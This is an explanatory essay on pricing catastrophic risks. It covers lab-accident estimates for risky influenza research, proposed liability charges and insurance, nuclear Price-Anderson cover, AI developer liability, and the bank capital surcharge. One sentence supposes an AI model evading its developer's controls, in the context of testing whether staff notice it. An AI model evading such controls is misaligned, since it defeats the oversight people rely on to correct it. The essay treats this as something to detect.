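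Past influenza pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, and Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed a strain that kills 1% to 60% of those it infects. Among 7 billion people, that means about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. (They printed 2 million and 1.4 billion, but their lowest expected toll, 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year, is consistent with 17 million.) They offered the calculation as an illustration and gave reasons it might be too high or too low. Most such work takes place in laboratories with extra precautions, which would lower the risk. But the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other safety levels, whose infections they left out, so the true infection rate in level 3 laboratories is probably above 0.2%.

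Ron Fouchier, the Dutch virologist behind one of the 2012 experiments, responded in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He used the same records and concluded that an infection would spread beyond his laboratory's staff less than once in 33 billion years. The table lists the steps that separate his result from the earlier one.

| Step in the lower estimate | Risk falls by a factor of | Basis |
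|---|---|---|
| Counts only viral infections (fewer than 1, instead of 4) | 4 | Accident records |
| Counts a staff of 10, instead of the average of 34 | 3.4 | Accident records |
| Sealed cabinets, protective gear, training, work in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination of staff | 2.9 | Studies of the general population |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | Drug studies |
| A vaccinated and treated worker gives off less virus | 100 | Assumption, with some studies |
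| Quarantine | 100 | At most 1 contact, instead of about 100 |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Assumption, with some animal data |
| All steps together | About 40 million | |

The first five steps leave a chance of 1 in a million per year that anyone on a staff of ten becomes infected. The last three reduce the chance that this person infects others to between 0.00025% and 0.003%. At the upper figure, the chance that a worker becomes infected and infects others is 3 in 100 billion a year, or once in 33 billion years. The two factors of 100 contribute the most to this result. The staff size, which is unrelated to precautions, matters only because of the charge's base. A charge per laboratory, unlike a charge per worker, is the same for 10 workers as for 34.

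### The disputed factors

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, objected to nearly every step of Fouchier's calculation. He had dropped the bacterial infections from his count but kept the years worked by bacteriology laboratories. When an event has not happened in n years, the conventional upper limit for its yearly rate is 3/n, but he had used 1/n. Even with all 2,044 laboratory-years, 3/n comes to 0.15%, close to the 0.2% Lipsitch and Inglesby had started from. They preferred records from one American institute, which had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. At that rate, a full-time staff of ten would have an infection every ten years. Fouchier's starting rate, before any allowance for precautions, implies one in 7,000 years. However, the institute's records run from 1982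 to 2003, and Fouchier argued that safety has improved since the older studies.

They called the factor of 10 for equipment and training arbitrary but agreed that these precautions deserve some credit. Many of the workers behind the 0.2% rate already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so reducing the rate for vaccines and drugs counts that protection twice. They thought a vaccinated and treated worker would be 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times, and saw no data supporting the factor of 100 for quarantine.

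Much of the gap between the estimates depends on whether anyone notices the accident, because staff can't treat or quarantine a colleague who doesn't know she was exposed. In Fouchier's calculation, drug treatment, reduced infectiousness and quarantine together lower the risk 50,000-fold. If staff miss one exposure in ten, these measures can lower it at most about tenfold, because they provide almost no protection in the missed cases. His estimate of 33 billion years would then fall to about 7 million.

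Nobody knows how many exposures staff miss, but the accident reports make it unlikely that the number is near zero. Of 128 incidents in reports to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 86 were due to human error, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Supplementary material for “Human error in high-biocontainment labs”* (2019). In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control that became public in 2014, people removed dangerous material from secure laboratories because they wrongly thought it was harmless or uncontaminated. A quarantine rule at the original laboratory does little when someone handles such material elsewhere.

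Some evidence also supported Fouchier. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* says that American laboratories at all safety levels reported 11 staff infections between 2004 and 2010, none of which spread to anyone else. But 11 cases without spread are compatible with a chance of spread as high as one in four per infection, and none of the 11 involved a virus. The record for the SARS virus is worse. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* lists three laboratory-associated outbreaks in 2003 and 2004, in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing.

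The argument about ferrets lowers the expected benefits of the experiments as well as the risk. If strains adapted to ferrets spread poorly among people, an accident is less dangerous, but the experiments are also a worse guide to which natural viruses threaten people. Lipsitch and Inglesby suppose that only a quarter of such strains would be dangerous to humans. The risk would then be a quarter of the original estimate, but health officials who relied on the experiments would focus on the wrong virus three times out of four.

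Their last objection applies to any very small probability. An estimate of 3 in 100 billion is useful only if the reasoning behind it is almost certainly right. Suppose a regulator is 99% sure of Fouchier's reasoning and assigns the remaining 1% to the lowest figure from the other side, 1 in 10,000. Her estimate should then be about 1 in a million, more than 30,000 times his, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that he is wrong.

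### Adding the risk to the grant

Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, proposed including the expected harm from risky pathogen research in the cost of the grant. They thought analysts could at least estimate the chance of an accident, whereas nobody can quantify what an experiment will teach. Funders already compare projects with uncertain benefits, so they would only need a price for the risk. If a $2 million experiment carried a $3 million charge, reviewers would ask whether it was the best use of $5 million.

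The public currently bears most of that cost. In 2007 an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease began at Pirbright, a British research site with badly maintained drains. Prosecutors couldn't show that any particular party had been negligent, so governments paid for the slaughter of livestock and farmers bore their own losses.

Farquhar and colleagues describe two ways to set the price. Under the first, the law would make laboratories liable for accidents even without negligence and require them to buy insurance, because a university could not pay the damages from a pandemic. Insurers would estimate the risk, and they would lose money if they set premiums too low. Under the second, a body commissioned by the state would estimate the expected deaths, convert them into dollars using the official value of a life, and charge the laboratory a fee. In either case, the laboratory's grant would have to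 cover the charge. An earlier version of the proposal, *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016), recommended that the government raise research budgets by the same amount. Laboratories could then do as much research as before, but safe projects would be cheaper relative to risky ones.

They gave no dollar figure, but one can be calculated from each estimate. If a pandemic costs $10 trillion, as in the running example, the charge per laboratory-year is $1 billion to $10 billion using Lipsitch and Inglesby's probabilities and $25 to $300 using Fouchier's. If a pandemic kills 17 million people and each life is valued at $10 million, the charges are about 17 times higher, at $17 billion to $170 billion using Lipsitch and Inglesby's probabilities and $420 to $5,000 using Fouchier's. Fouchier considered the assumed infection and death rates unrealistic,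 so his own figure would be lower still.

Neither charge would help a funder choose between projects. The NIH spends less than $50 billion a year on all of medicine, so research budgets could not rise enough to cover a charge in the billions, and the charge would amount to a ban. A charge of $300 would be less than the cost of calculating it. Pricing the risk is useful only if someone can narrow the range of estimates, and much of the case for the proposal is that it would pay people to do that. An insurer that lowers its premiums for safer equipment also gives laboratories a reason to install it and engineers a reason to invent it. Risk specialists would make the estimates, and scientists would still decide which research is worth its full cost.

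However, insurers may not want the business, because a pandemic could bankrupt the largest of them and modelling the risk might cost more than such a small market would ever earn. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the state could subsidise the models and cap the liability, as the United States does for nuclear power. But the cap would then largely determine the premium. With liability limited to $10 billion, insurers would cover 0.1% of a $10 trillion loss. On the higher estimate, the premium would be $1 million to $10 million, which is affordable only because it leaves out the other 99.9% of the harm. On the lower estimate, it would be between 2.5 and 30 cents.

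Liability also works badly when a criminal or terrorist misuses published results, because victims would struggle to trace the harm to one laboratory. A state fee avoids that problem, but laboratories and their critics would lobby the assessor who sets it, and the assessor doesn't lose money by getting it wrong. Either charge could discourage laboratories from reporting accidents, which would make the data for future estimates less reliable. Farquhar and colleagues would therefore forbid insurers to raise premiums after a report, or have the state ignore recent accidents when it sets the fee, although both remedies make the charge respond more slowly to evidence. Risky work could also move to countries that don't charge for it, but leading journals could require proof of insurance before they publish.

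### What governments did instead

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. About 18 NIH projects may have met that description. The government wanted an independent analysis of risks and benefits within a year, according to *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* (Rozell, 2015). The NIH hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, and asked it to estimate the absolute risk of an accident. Too much accident data was missing, so the firm mainly compared the risks of different kinds of work.

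*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* takes from Gryphon's report a yearly chance of 0.002% to 0.1% that an accident in American research of this type causes a pandemic. If the pandemic caused a $10 trillion loss, the charge for the whole country would be $200 million to $10 billion a year, or $11 million to $560 million for each of 18 projects if they shared it equally. This range is far narrower than the one between Fouchier and his critics. However, a state fee would have had to rest on absolute figures like these, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues remark that Gryphon did not fully support the ones it presented.

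The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, and a federal committee began to review the riskiest proposals before they received funding. In May 2024 the White House issued a broader review policy. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, Trump signed an executive order that required agencies to suspend funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research and officials to replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. Researchers who break the new rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. This penalty applies only to violations, so a laboratory that complies pays nothing for the risk it still imposes.

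All these measures are quantity instruments, so no official has to choose between a charge of $300 and one of $10 billion. But when a committee approves a project, outsiders can't see what probability its members assumed. Lipsitch, Inglesby and Fouchier published the factors in their estimates, so readers can see that they disagree far more about what happens after an infection than about how often infections occur.

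A regulator could use the same factors to set a charge, giving each a cautious default value that a laboratory could replace with evidence. Starting from $1 billion, a laboratory that proved its staff notice and contain 99 exposures in 100 would pay about $10 million. If it also proved that its equipment prevents nine infections in ten, it would pay about $1 million. Routine blood tests of staff could show how many infections go unnoticed. An AI developer could stage incidents to measure how often its staff notice a model that evades their controls. But no safe test would show how easily a new strain spreads among people, so that factor would remain a matter of judgement.

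## Nuclear power: compulsory cover with a limit

Since 1957, American law has required nuclear operators to insure against accidents and has limited how much they can owe. Farquhar and colleagues considered this kind of arrangement for laboratories. Congress passed this law, the Price-Anderson Act, because utilities and reactor makers were unwilling to enter the business while a single accident could ruin them. Insurers then had almost no record of reactor accidents to work from, and the record of severe ones is still short.

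### Who pays after an accident

Under the Price-Anderson Act, a reactor's owner takes on all liability for nuclear damage to the public and, after a severe release, gives up most legal defences. In return, the state limits the total liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the layers of funding, each of which pays only when the one before it has run out.

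| Layer | Who pays | Current amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers, in return for a yearly premium | First $500 million per site |
| Industry payments | Owners of all 95 large reactors, after the accident | Up to $158 million per reactor, $15.0 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5% more, about $0.75 billion in total |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount |

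If an accident does $8 billion of damage, the insurers pay $500 million and reactor owners share the other $7.5 billion, about $79 million per reactor. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so the payments take a little over three years. If the damage is $100 billion, the industry's money covers about a sixth of it, and the victims depend on Congress for the rest.

Only the insurers need to estimate a probability in advance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025. No American accident has exhausted the first layer. The most expensive was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, for which insurers paid about $71 million, including living expenses for evacuated families.

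An owner's share of the industry payments doesn't depend on fault. In the $8 billion accident, the owner of the damaged reactor pays the same $79 million as the owner of any other reactor. An owner with one reactor bears only about 1% of the damage above the first layer, even when the total is far below the limit. This gives operators a reason to care how their competitors run their plants, but it doesn't make a careless operator pay for most of the damage it causes.

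The industry payments also depend on how reactors are counted. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors counts as one reactor, so its owner owes at most $166 million including the surcharge, rather than the $996 million owed if each counted separately. Reactors below 100 megawatts are exempt from these payments. Their owners carry at most $74 million of insurance, and total liability is capped at $560 million.

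### A fee based on power output

The 1957 act also had the state stand behind the operators, with up to $500 million for damage beyond their insurance. It charged for this indemnity at a rate that still appears in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 140.7 Fees*: $30 a year for every thousand kilowatts of thermal power, which is the heat a reactor produces. A thousand kilowatts is a megawatt, so

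fee per year = $30 × thermal power in megawatts

The fee for a 3,000-megawatt reactor is $90,000 a year. If every accident that drew on the indemnity used all $500 million, that fee would match the expected cost at odds of about 1 in 5,600 a year. The fee for a 1,500-megawatt reactor is $45,000, which would match odds half as high, but the formula doesn't account for how likely either reactor is to have an accident.

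A reactor's size is a reasonable proxy for how much radioactive material could escape. But an operator who installs a second emergency cooling system, or trains its staff twice as often, pays the same $90,000 as one who does neither. The only way to reduce the fee is to build a smaller reactor, and an owner who builds two half-size reactors to produce the same electricity still pays $90,000 in total. The fee is in effect a very small tax on capacity, around a thousandth of a cent per kilowatt-hour.

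The rate falls in steps to $6 as the state's share of the cover shrinks. For large reactors, industry payments now fill the gap between private insurance and the limit, so the state charges only a minimum fee of $100 or $1,000 a year. Small reactors still depend on the state. One with 250 megawatts of thermal power in a densely populated area has to carry $74 million of insurance, and the state covers the next $486 million for a fee of $7,500.

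The formula for that reactor's insurance is slightly better designed than the fee. The Code of Federal Regulations requires cover of $185 per thermal kilowatt, multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 that rises with the number of people living nearby. In a remote area, the same reactor would need about $46 million. The formula therefore rewards a safer location, but again not safer operation.

### What full cover would cost

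A limit on liability saves operators the premium they would otherwise pay to insure against damage above the limit. Economists call this saving an implicit subsidy. It is roughly the part of a Pigouvian levy that the operators don't pay, and several economists have tried to calculate it.

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated the expected damage above the liability limit. They fitted a curve to the premium for the first $160 million of cover, which reflects what insurers expect to pay for each reactor, and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate of the chance of a worst-case loss. They put the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year under the old limit of $560 million, and $22 million after Congress raised the limit to about $7 billion in 1988.

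Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment under the same title, found that this calculation was based on a misreading of the insurance contracts. It included insurance payments only for accidents with total damage below $160 million, but insurers paid the first $160 million of damage from any accident, however large. Correcting this reduced the estimated subsidy to $13.3 million under the old limit and $2.3 million under the new one.

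The method remains fragile even with the contracts read correctly. In the fitted curve, the chance that damage exceeds q is

P(damage > q) = 1 / (1 + Aq^b)

where the premium and the worst-case estimate determine A and b. For large losses this is a fat tail of the kind Weitzman worried about, and the expected damage is infinite unless b is greater than 1. If it is, the expected damage above a high limit K is approximately K × P(damage > K) / (b − 1). Reducing b from 1.1 to 1.01 multiplies the result by ten if the chance of passing the limit stays the same.

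In *Capping Environmental Liability*, Heyes and Liston-Heyes give the worst-case figure behind the American estimates as a chance of 8 in 10 million per year of a loss of at least $10 billion. A loss of exactly $10 billion would add only $8,000 a year to the expected damage. For the formula to turn this into a subsidy of $2.3 million, b would have to be about 1.005. If b were 1.05, the subsidy would be about a tenth as large, and no accident data could measure b precisely enough to distinguish the two values.

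They also applied the method to a Canadian reactor at Darlington, Ontario, where the operator's liability was capped at C$75 million. They ran ten combinations of inputs, because experts disagreed about both the probability and the cost of the worst accident. The losses ranged from C$1 billion to C$100 billion, and the probabilities were 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. The subsidy ranged from C$0.67 million to C$208 million per reactor per year, and the assumed loss accounted for nearly all of this range. Raising the probability tenfold roughly doubled the subsidy at most and sometimes raised it by less than 10%, whereas in Pigou's formula it would raise the levy tenfold. The fitting rule may be the reason. It compares the curve with each of the two inputs and requires the product of the two ratios to be close to 1, so a curve can satisfy it while being far too high on one input and far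 too low on the other.

Anthony Heyes later rejected the precision of both American estimates. In the policy magazine Regulation (2002), he explained that the method assumes someone inside the insurance company knows the true odds and has set the premium accordingly, so an economist can work out the odds from the premium. "Of course, no such person exists," he wrote, and he called the situation "symmetric ignorance". His own guess was a subsidy of between 0.5 and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $40 million to $2.4 billion a year for a reactor that generates 8 billion kilowatt-hours annually. The low end is about 17 times the corrected estimate he had co-written.

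In *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), the Congressional Budget Office used accident studies by two government agencies to estimate the premium for full cover, then subtracted the premium for cover up to the limit, by then about $10 billion. The difference was probably less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. This estimate relies on engineers' calculations of the accident odds, while Dubin and Rothwell's relies on both the insurers and the shape of a curve.

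All these calculations assume that without the limit an operator would buy full cover and keep running the plant. Horst (2006), in *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, objected that the operator might close it instead. If a reactor earns $50 million a year under the limit and full cover would cost an extra $200 million, the owner would shut it and lose $50 million, so the limit is worth only $50 million to the owner. Bankruptcy also limits what a company can lose, even without a legal limit. Horst's objection concerns the benefit to operators and doesn't change the expected harm to people who live near the reactor, which is what a Pigouvian levy should charge for.

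### Pricing from engineering and inspection

An insurer with few past losses to go on can still estimate a plant's risk from its components. Engineers estimate how often each pump, valve and power supply fails, work out which combinations would damage the core, and add up the probabilities of those combinations. If a cooling pump fails in 1 year out of 1,000 and its backup fails in 1 out of every 1,000 such emergencies, both fail together about once in a million years. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent. If 1% of the pump failures come from floods that also disable the backup, the chance of losing both is about ten times higher.

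For the type of reactor at Darlington, published estimates of the annual probability of the most severe kind of accident ranged from 8.5 in 10 million to more than 1 in 100,000. The highest estimate was about 13 times the lowest, compared with 40 million times in the dispute over bird flu. Estimates of the damage varied more widely, by a factor of 100. Multiplying probability by damage gives an expected loss from such an accident of C$850 a year using the low estimates and about C$1.1 million a year using the high ones. A regulator could tolerate an error of that size more easily than the range for AI, because even the higher charge would not close the plant.

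American insurers adjust each plant's premium for its size, the population and property nearby, and the chance of an accident. They also send in specialist engineers. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, emphasises that American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the liability cover, has no competitors. It can give operators its inspection reports and safety advice without worrying that a rival will copy them or offer laxer terms. A separate insurer owned by the utilities, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers damage to the plants themselves. It requires members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry inspects its own plants. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the regulator, and two top executives lost their jobs.

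It is hard to tell how much of the industry's safety record comes from insurance. Trout cites research that describes the institute as very effective but credits peer pressure, fear of losing public trust and the constant threat of regulation. Horst reports that Dubin and Rothwell found no sign that plants in densely populated areas adopted safety improvements sooner. They should have done so if liability guided their decisions. Operators of unreliable plants did move faster, which suggests that they were worried about lost output. After a near-accident at the Davis-Besse plant, the owner paid a fine of about $6 million but reportedly spent hundreds of millions on repairs and replacement electricity.

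The absence of a catastrophe doesn't show whether bad incentives have made accidents more likely. If each reactor has an 8 in 10 million chance a year of a $10 billion accident, 95 reactors would have one about every 13,000 years. If bad incentives had made such accidents a hundred times more likely, there would still be only about one every 130 years.

Heyes thought the limit must weaken operators' incentives to prevent accidents, because they don't pay for damage above it. He granted, though, that losing a plant is already a heavy penalty and that regulators restrict how far operators can skimp on safety. In Horst's model, a limit could in some cases make accidents less likely than full liability would, if the regulator required firms to spend their liability savings on safety.

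### Trout's case for AI

Trout wants developers of the most advanced AI models to be liable for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. As in the nuclear system, liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove negligence, and exclusive, so only the developer would pay. Liability would also be limited, and insurance would be compulsory.

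Trout argues that a limit on liability need not make developers more careless, because bankruptcy already limits what they can lose. If the law sets a limit well above what a developer could pay and requires it to insure up to that amount, the developer bears more of the expected loss than before. He thinks raising the limit much above $200 billion would mainly reduce the amount of AI work and do little to make developers more careful. He also expects the most successful developers to be those who most underestimate the danger, since they invest when others hold back. A premium makes these developers pay now for a risk they underestimate.

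Trout (2025) refines the proposal in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concluding that insurance would do the most good if a few large developers bought catastrophe cover from a single specialised insurer, ideally one they owned jointly. This insurer would gain from funding safety research because no competitor could profit from it. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in compulsory cover, although he states that it did not finance the study. He has separately proposed a state indemnity, with a fee based on expert surveys, for losses that private insurers cannot cover.

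In the running example, a $200 billion limit covers 2% of a $10 trillion loss. The fair premium is $200 million if the training run adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, $2 million at 1 in 100,000 and $20,000 at 1 in 10 million. Trout's $200 billion limit is still very large by insurance standards. After nearly 70 years of covering nuclear sites, private insurers offer at most $500 million per site, 1/400 as much.

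Reactors are easier to insure than AI models. The American system has only 95 large ones, they run for decades, and engineers understand the physics of how a core overheats. A reactor also contains a known amount of radioactive material, which puts some limit on the damage. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, in which three reactors released radioactive material, cost the public more than $90 billion, a little under 1% of the loss in the running example. An AI developer, by contrast, may replace its model within months, and no one has a comparable theory of how the new one might fail. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on current AI insurance proposals, also reports that three providers supply the models behind over 80% of deployments, so a single defect could cause losses at many insured firms at once. This makes it harder for insurance to work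 in the ordinary way, with the many who have no accident paying for the few who do.

### Paying after the accident

Of Price-Anderson's provisions, the industry payments deal most directly with unknown odds. Operators make these payments only after an accident, so officials don't have to forecast how often accidents will happen. If accidents turn out to be a hundred times more frequent than everyone believed, operators pay a hundred times as often, without any official revising a rate.

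But operators still have to act on some estimate beforehand. A firm that puts the odds of a catastrophe at 1 in 10 million will barely consider a bill it might receive afterward, even if the true odds are 1 in 1,000. Payment after the event therefore leaves the forecasting to the firms, and if Trout is right about who succeeds in AI, the leading developers would be the worst people to do it. His case for a premium paid in advance also applies to this half of the nuclear system.

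The rules also require each operator to show every year that it could pay its share, for example with a bond, a letter of credit or sufficient cash flow. If an operator fails to pay, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can pay on its behalf and take a claim on its property. These guarantees are realistic because the owners of the other 94 reactors would normally still be selling electricity after an accident at one. They would be less reliable if the accident led the government to close every reactor.

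AI developers would be less able than reactor operators to pay for a catastrophe. If ten developers shared a $10 trillion loss, each would owe $1 trillion. If the law capped each developer's share at $158 million, as it does for a reactor, they would raise $1.58 billion in total, less than 0.02% of the loss. A catastrophe on that scale would probably also destroy the market value and future income they would need to pay their shares. The government could step in, as Japan's did after Fukushima, but it would be collecting taxes from the same damaged economy.

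Trout's definition of a critical occurrence includes events that could easily have become catastrophes. After such a near miss, the developers would still be there to pay. But the damage would be too small to determine how much they owe, so someone would have to judge how close the event came to disaster. That again means estimating a probability, though with the details of a real incident to work from.

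## Large banks: charging by relative danger

Bank regulators also have to guard against rare and very costly failures, but they do it without having to agree on what a financial crisis would cost. In July 2015, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, announced that the most dangerous American banks would have to hold extra capital, and it phased in the requirement between 2016 and 2019. The Federal Reserve sets the amount for each bank by comparing it with a less dangerous bank whose risk the regulator accepts.

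### Why a large bank's failure harms others

A failing large bank sells assets in a hurry, which pushes down their price and causes losses at other banks that own similar assets. Banks that lent to it may not be repaid, and customers who relied on it for payments have to find a replacement during a panic. The Federal Reserve's *Calibrating the GSIB Surcharge*, the paper that explains the 2015 rule, calls the failures and near-failures of such firms key drivers of the 2007–08 crisis and the recession that followed. Expected rescues make the problem worse, because lenders who think the government will save a very large bank charge it less interest, which gives the bank a reason to borrow more and grow larger.

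A bank pays for its loans and investments partly with borrowed money and partly with its shareholders' money, which is called capital. Losses reduce the capital first, so a bank with more capital can survive larger losses. Regulators set the required capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. Global systemically important banks (GSIBs), whose failure would do the most damage, must hold additional capital, called a surcharge. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, a 2% surcharge is $20 billion.

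The surcharge is a capital requirement, not a tax. The bank keeps the $20 billion and can lend it out, and the government receives nothing. It still has a cost, because banks regard shareholders' money as more expensive than debt. If that money costs 5 cents more per dollar each year, the surcharge in this example costs the bank $1 billion a year. A bank that falls short faces limits on dividends and bonuses. The extra capital makes failure less likely even if the bank takes no more care than before, whereas a tax reduces a risk only if the firm responds to it.

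### The Basel score

The Basel Committee, in which central banks and supervisors agree on international standards, uses 13 indicators to score the danger each bank poses. The indicators fall into five categories, each weighted 20%. *Global systemically important banks* sets out the weights. An earlier version includes a worked example for an invented bank, whose scores appear in the last column.

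| Category | Indicators and weights | Example score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) | 250 |
| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims and foreign liabilities (10% each) | 62.5 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on financial firms, debts to them, securities issued (6.67% each) | 208.3 |
| Substitutability | Assets held for clients, payments (6.67% each); underwriting, trading volume (3.33% each) | 500 |
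| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, securities held for trading or sale, hard-to-value assets (6.67% each) | 391.7 |

Each indicator score is the bank's share of the total for a sample of the world's largest banks, multiplied by 10,000. The invented bank has €2 trillion of the sample's €80 trillion in exposures, or 2.5%, so it scores 250 for size. A bank becomes a GSIB at 130 points, with a surcharge of 1%. The surcharge rises by half a percentage point for every 100 points above that, up to 2.5%, and then jumps to 3.5% at 530 points. The invented bank's five category scores average 283 after rounding, so its surcharge is 1.5%.

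The weights are a judgement about what makes a failure harmful. The invented bank would have scored 837 for substitutability, which measures how hard a bank would be to replace, but the Basel Committee caps that score at 500 because the category had influenced the results more than intended. Without the cap, the bank's overall score would be 350 and its surcharge would be 2%.

The score measures only the harm a bank's failure would do, not how likely the failure is. A careful bank and a reckless one with the same activities get the same score, though the reckless one may need more capital in dollars because its assets carry higher risk weights. The score is also relative, so if every bank in the sample doubled in size, no score would change, even though each failure might do more damage.

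### Equal expected harm

The Federal Reserve uses its "expected impact framework" to decide how much capital a given score should require. Under this framework, the surcharge should make the expected harm from failure (probability times damage) the same for a GSIB as for a "reference bank", a large bank that is not a GSIB.

Suppose the reference bank has a 1% chance of failing in a year and its failure would do $100 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $1 billion. If a GSIB's failure would do four times as much damage, its expected harm at the same probability is $4 billion. To bring that down to $1 billion, its probability of failure must fall to 0.25%.

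Past bank returns show how much capital this takes. The Federal Reserve collected the annual returns of the 50 largest American bank holding companies from 1987 to 2014, as a percentage of their risk-weighted assets, and fitted a curve to the worst 5%:

return = 2.18 × ln(p) − 4.36

Here p is the percentage of cases in which a bank does at least this badly. In the worst 1% of cases, a bank loses at least 4.36% of its risk-weighted assets. In the worst 0.25%, it loses at least 7.38%. A bank that can absorb losses of 7.38% instead of 4.36% therefore fails a quarter as often, and the extra capital is the difference, about 3 percentage points. In general,

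surcharge = 2.18 × ln(damage ratio)

where the damage ratio is the GSIB's damage divided by the reference bank's. Each doubling of the ratio adds about 1.5 points.

The reference bank's own probability of failure cancels out of the formula. If it were 0.1% instead of 1%, the GSIB would have to reduce its own probability of failure to 0.025%, which would still take 3 points of capital. The cancellation depends on each extra point of capital reducing the probability of failure by the same proportion.

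The surcharge doesn't depend on the cost of a crisis either. If every failure turned out to cost ten times as much, the expected harm from each bank would rise from $1 billion to $10 billion a year, but the surcharge under the expected impact framework would stay the same, and no bank would pay for that harm. A Pigouvian levy would charge for the remaining harm, while the surcharge only makes a GSIB no more dangerous than the reference bank. The Federal Reserve considered setting each surcharge where its social costs equal its benefits, or where it cancels the advantage of cheaper borrowing, but rejected both options partly because it could not estimate the necessary figures precisely enough for individual banks.

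### Which reference, and which data

The choice of reference bank determines how much risk the public must accept. The Federal Reserve considered four candidates and scored them in two ways. Method 1 is essentially the Basel score. Method 2 replaces substitutability with a bank's reliance on short-term market funding, which can disappear in a panic. JPMorgan Chase, then the highest-scoring American bank, had 473 points under method 1 and 857 under method 2. The table applies the formula to those scores.

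| Reference bank | Its score, method 1 | JPMorgan's surcharge | Its score, method 2 | JPMorgan's surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion in assets | 3 | 11.0% | 37 | 6.9% |
| $250 billion in assets | 23 | 6.6% | 60 | 5.8% |
| Highest-scoring American bank that is not a GSIB | 51 | 4.9% | 85 | 5.0% |
| Hypothetical bank on the cut-off line | 130 | 2.8% | 100 | 4.7% |

The Federal Reserve chose the last row, the most lenient under both methods, and requires each bank to meet the higher of its two surcharges. Under method 1, the candidates' scores differ by a factor of 43, but the surcharges differ only by a factor of about four because the formula uses the logarithm of the damage ratio. A Pigouvian levy, which is proportional to damage, would have differed by a factor of 43. Bank regulators can therefore disagree widely about relative damage and still set requirements of similar size.

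They still need the damage ratio, and nobody has measured it. The Federal Reserve assumes that a bank with twice the score would do twice the damage, although it suspects the true figure is higher, since larger fire sales push prices down further. The Clearing House, a trade group for banks, also objected to this step in *TCH Publishes Research Note on the Methodology Used to Calibrate the U.S* (2016), complaining that the method assumes the losses instead of estimating them. It added that the estimated link between capital and failure is very sensitive to how one calculates it. Jiron, Passmore and Werman, in *An empirical foundation for calibrating the G-SIB surcharge*, keep the framework but propose new estimates of that link and of the damage, and a statistical method for choosing the reference bank.

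The returns cover about 1,400 bank-years, but a crisis hits many banks at once, so the data contain far fewer independent disasters. Government rescues in 2008 also prevented some losses, so the data make banks look safer than they were. Reforms since then may have made banks safer than the data suggest. The Federal Reserve assumed these two errors roughly cancel out. If the slope of the curve were 3 instead of 2.18, a bank whose failure would do four times the damage would need a surcharge of 4.2% instead of 3%.

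### Shrinking for the reporting date

Banks report many of the indicators as they stand on 31 December, so they can lower their surcharge by shrinking for a few days. Suppose a bank's method 2 score is 535 for most of the year but drops 2% to 524 on the last day. Its surcharge falls from 3% to 2.5%. If the bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, it needs $5 billion less capital.

The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal to revise the surcharge, collects evidence that this happens. Jared Berry, Akber Khan and Marcelo Rezende found that American GSIBs cut their privately traded derivatives more at year-end than other banks did. The comparison helps rule out a seasonal lull in trading, which would affect both groups. Claudio Bassi and colleagues found that the surcharge leads GSIBs to cut back their repo business (short-term loans secured by bonds)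 at year-end. This can disrupt the markets that depend on those loans. The Federal Reserve has also noticed that method 2 scores tend to cluster just below the points where the surcharge rises, especially at year-end.

Using quarterly reports from 2017 to 2024, the Federal Reserve estimates that yearly averages would raise the banks' scores by 2% to 3% under method 1 and about 2% under method 2. The largest effect is on derivatives. The average change is small but enough to move a bank across a nearby threshold. It may also understate the problem, since quarterly figures can miss a dip that occurs at the end of every quarter.

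The proposal would replace year-end figures with averages of daily or monthly values. It would also cut the steps in the method 2 surcharge from 0.5 to 0.1 points, so the bank in the example would save $1 billion of capital instead of $5 billion. SIFMA's *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rule*, a letter from several trade associations, asks for monthly instead of daily averages for derivatives. The international score still uses year-end figures, and the Basel Committee used those for 2024 in its 2025 assessment.

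### The dispute over growth

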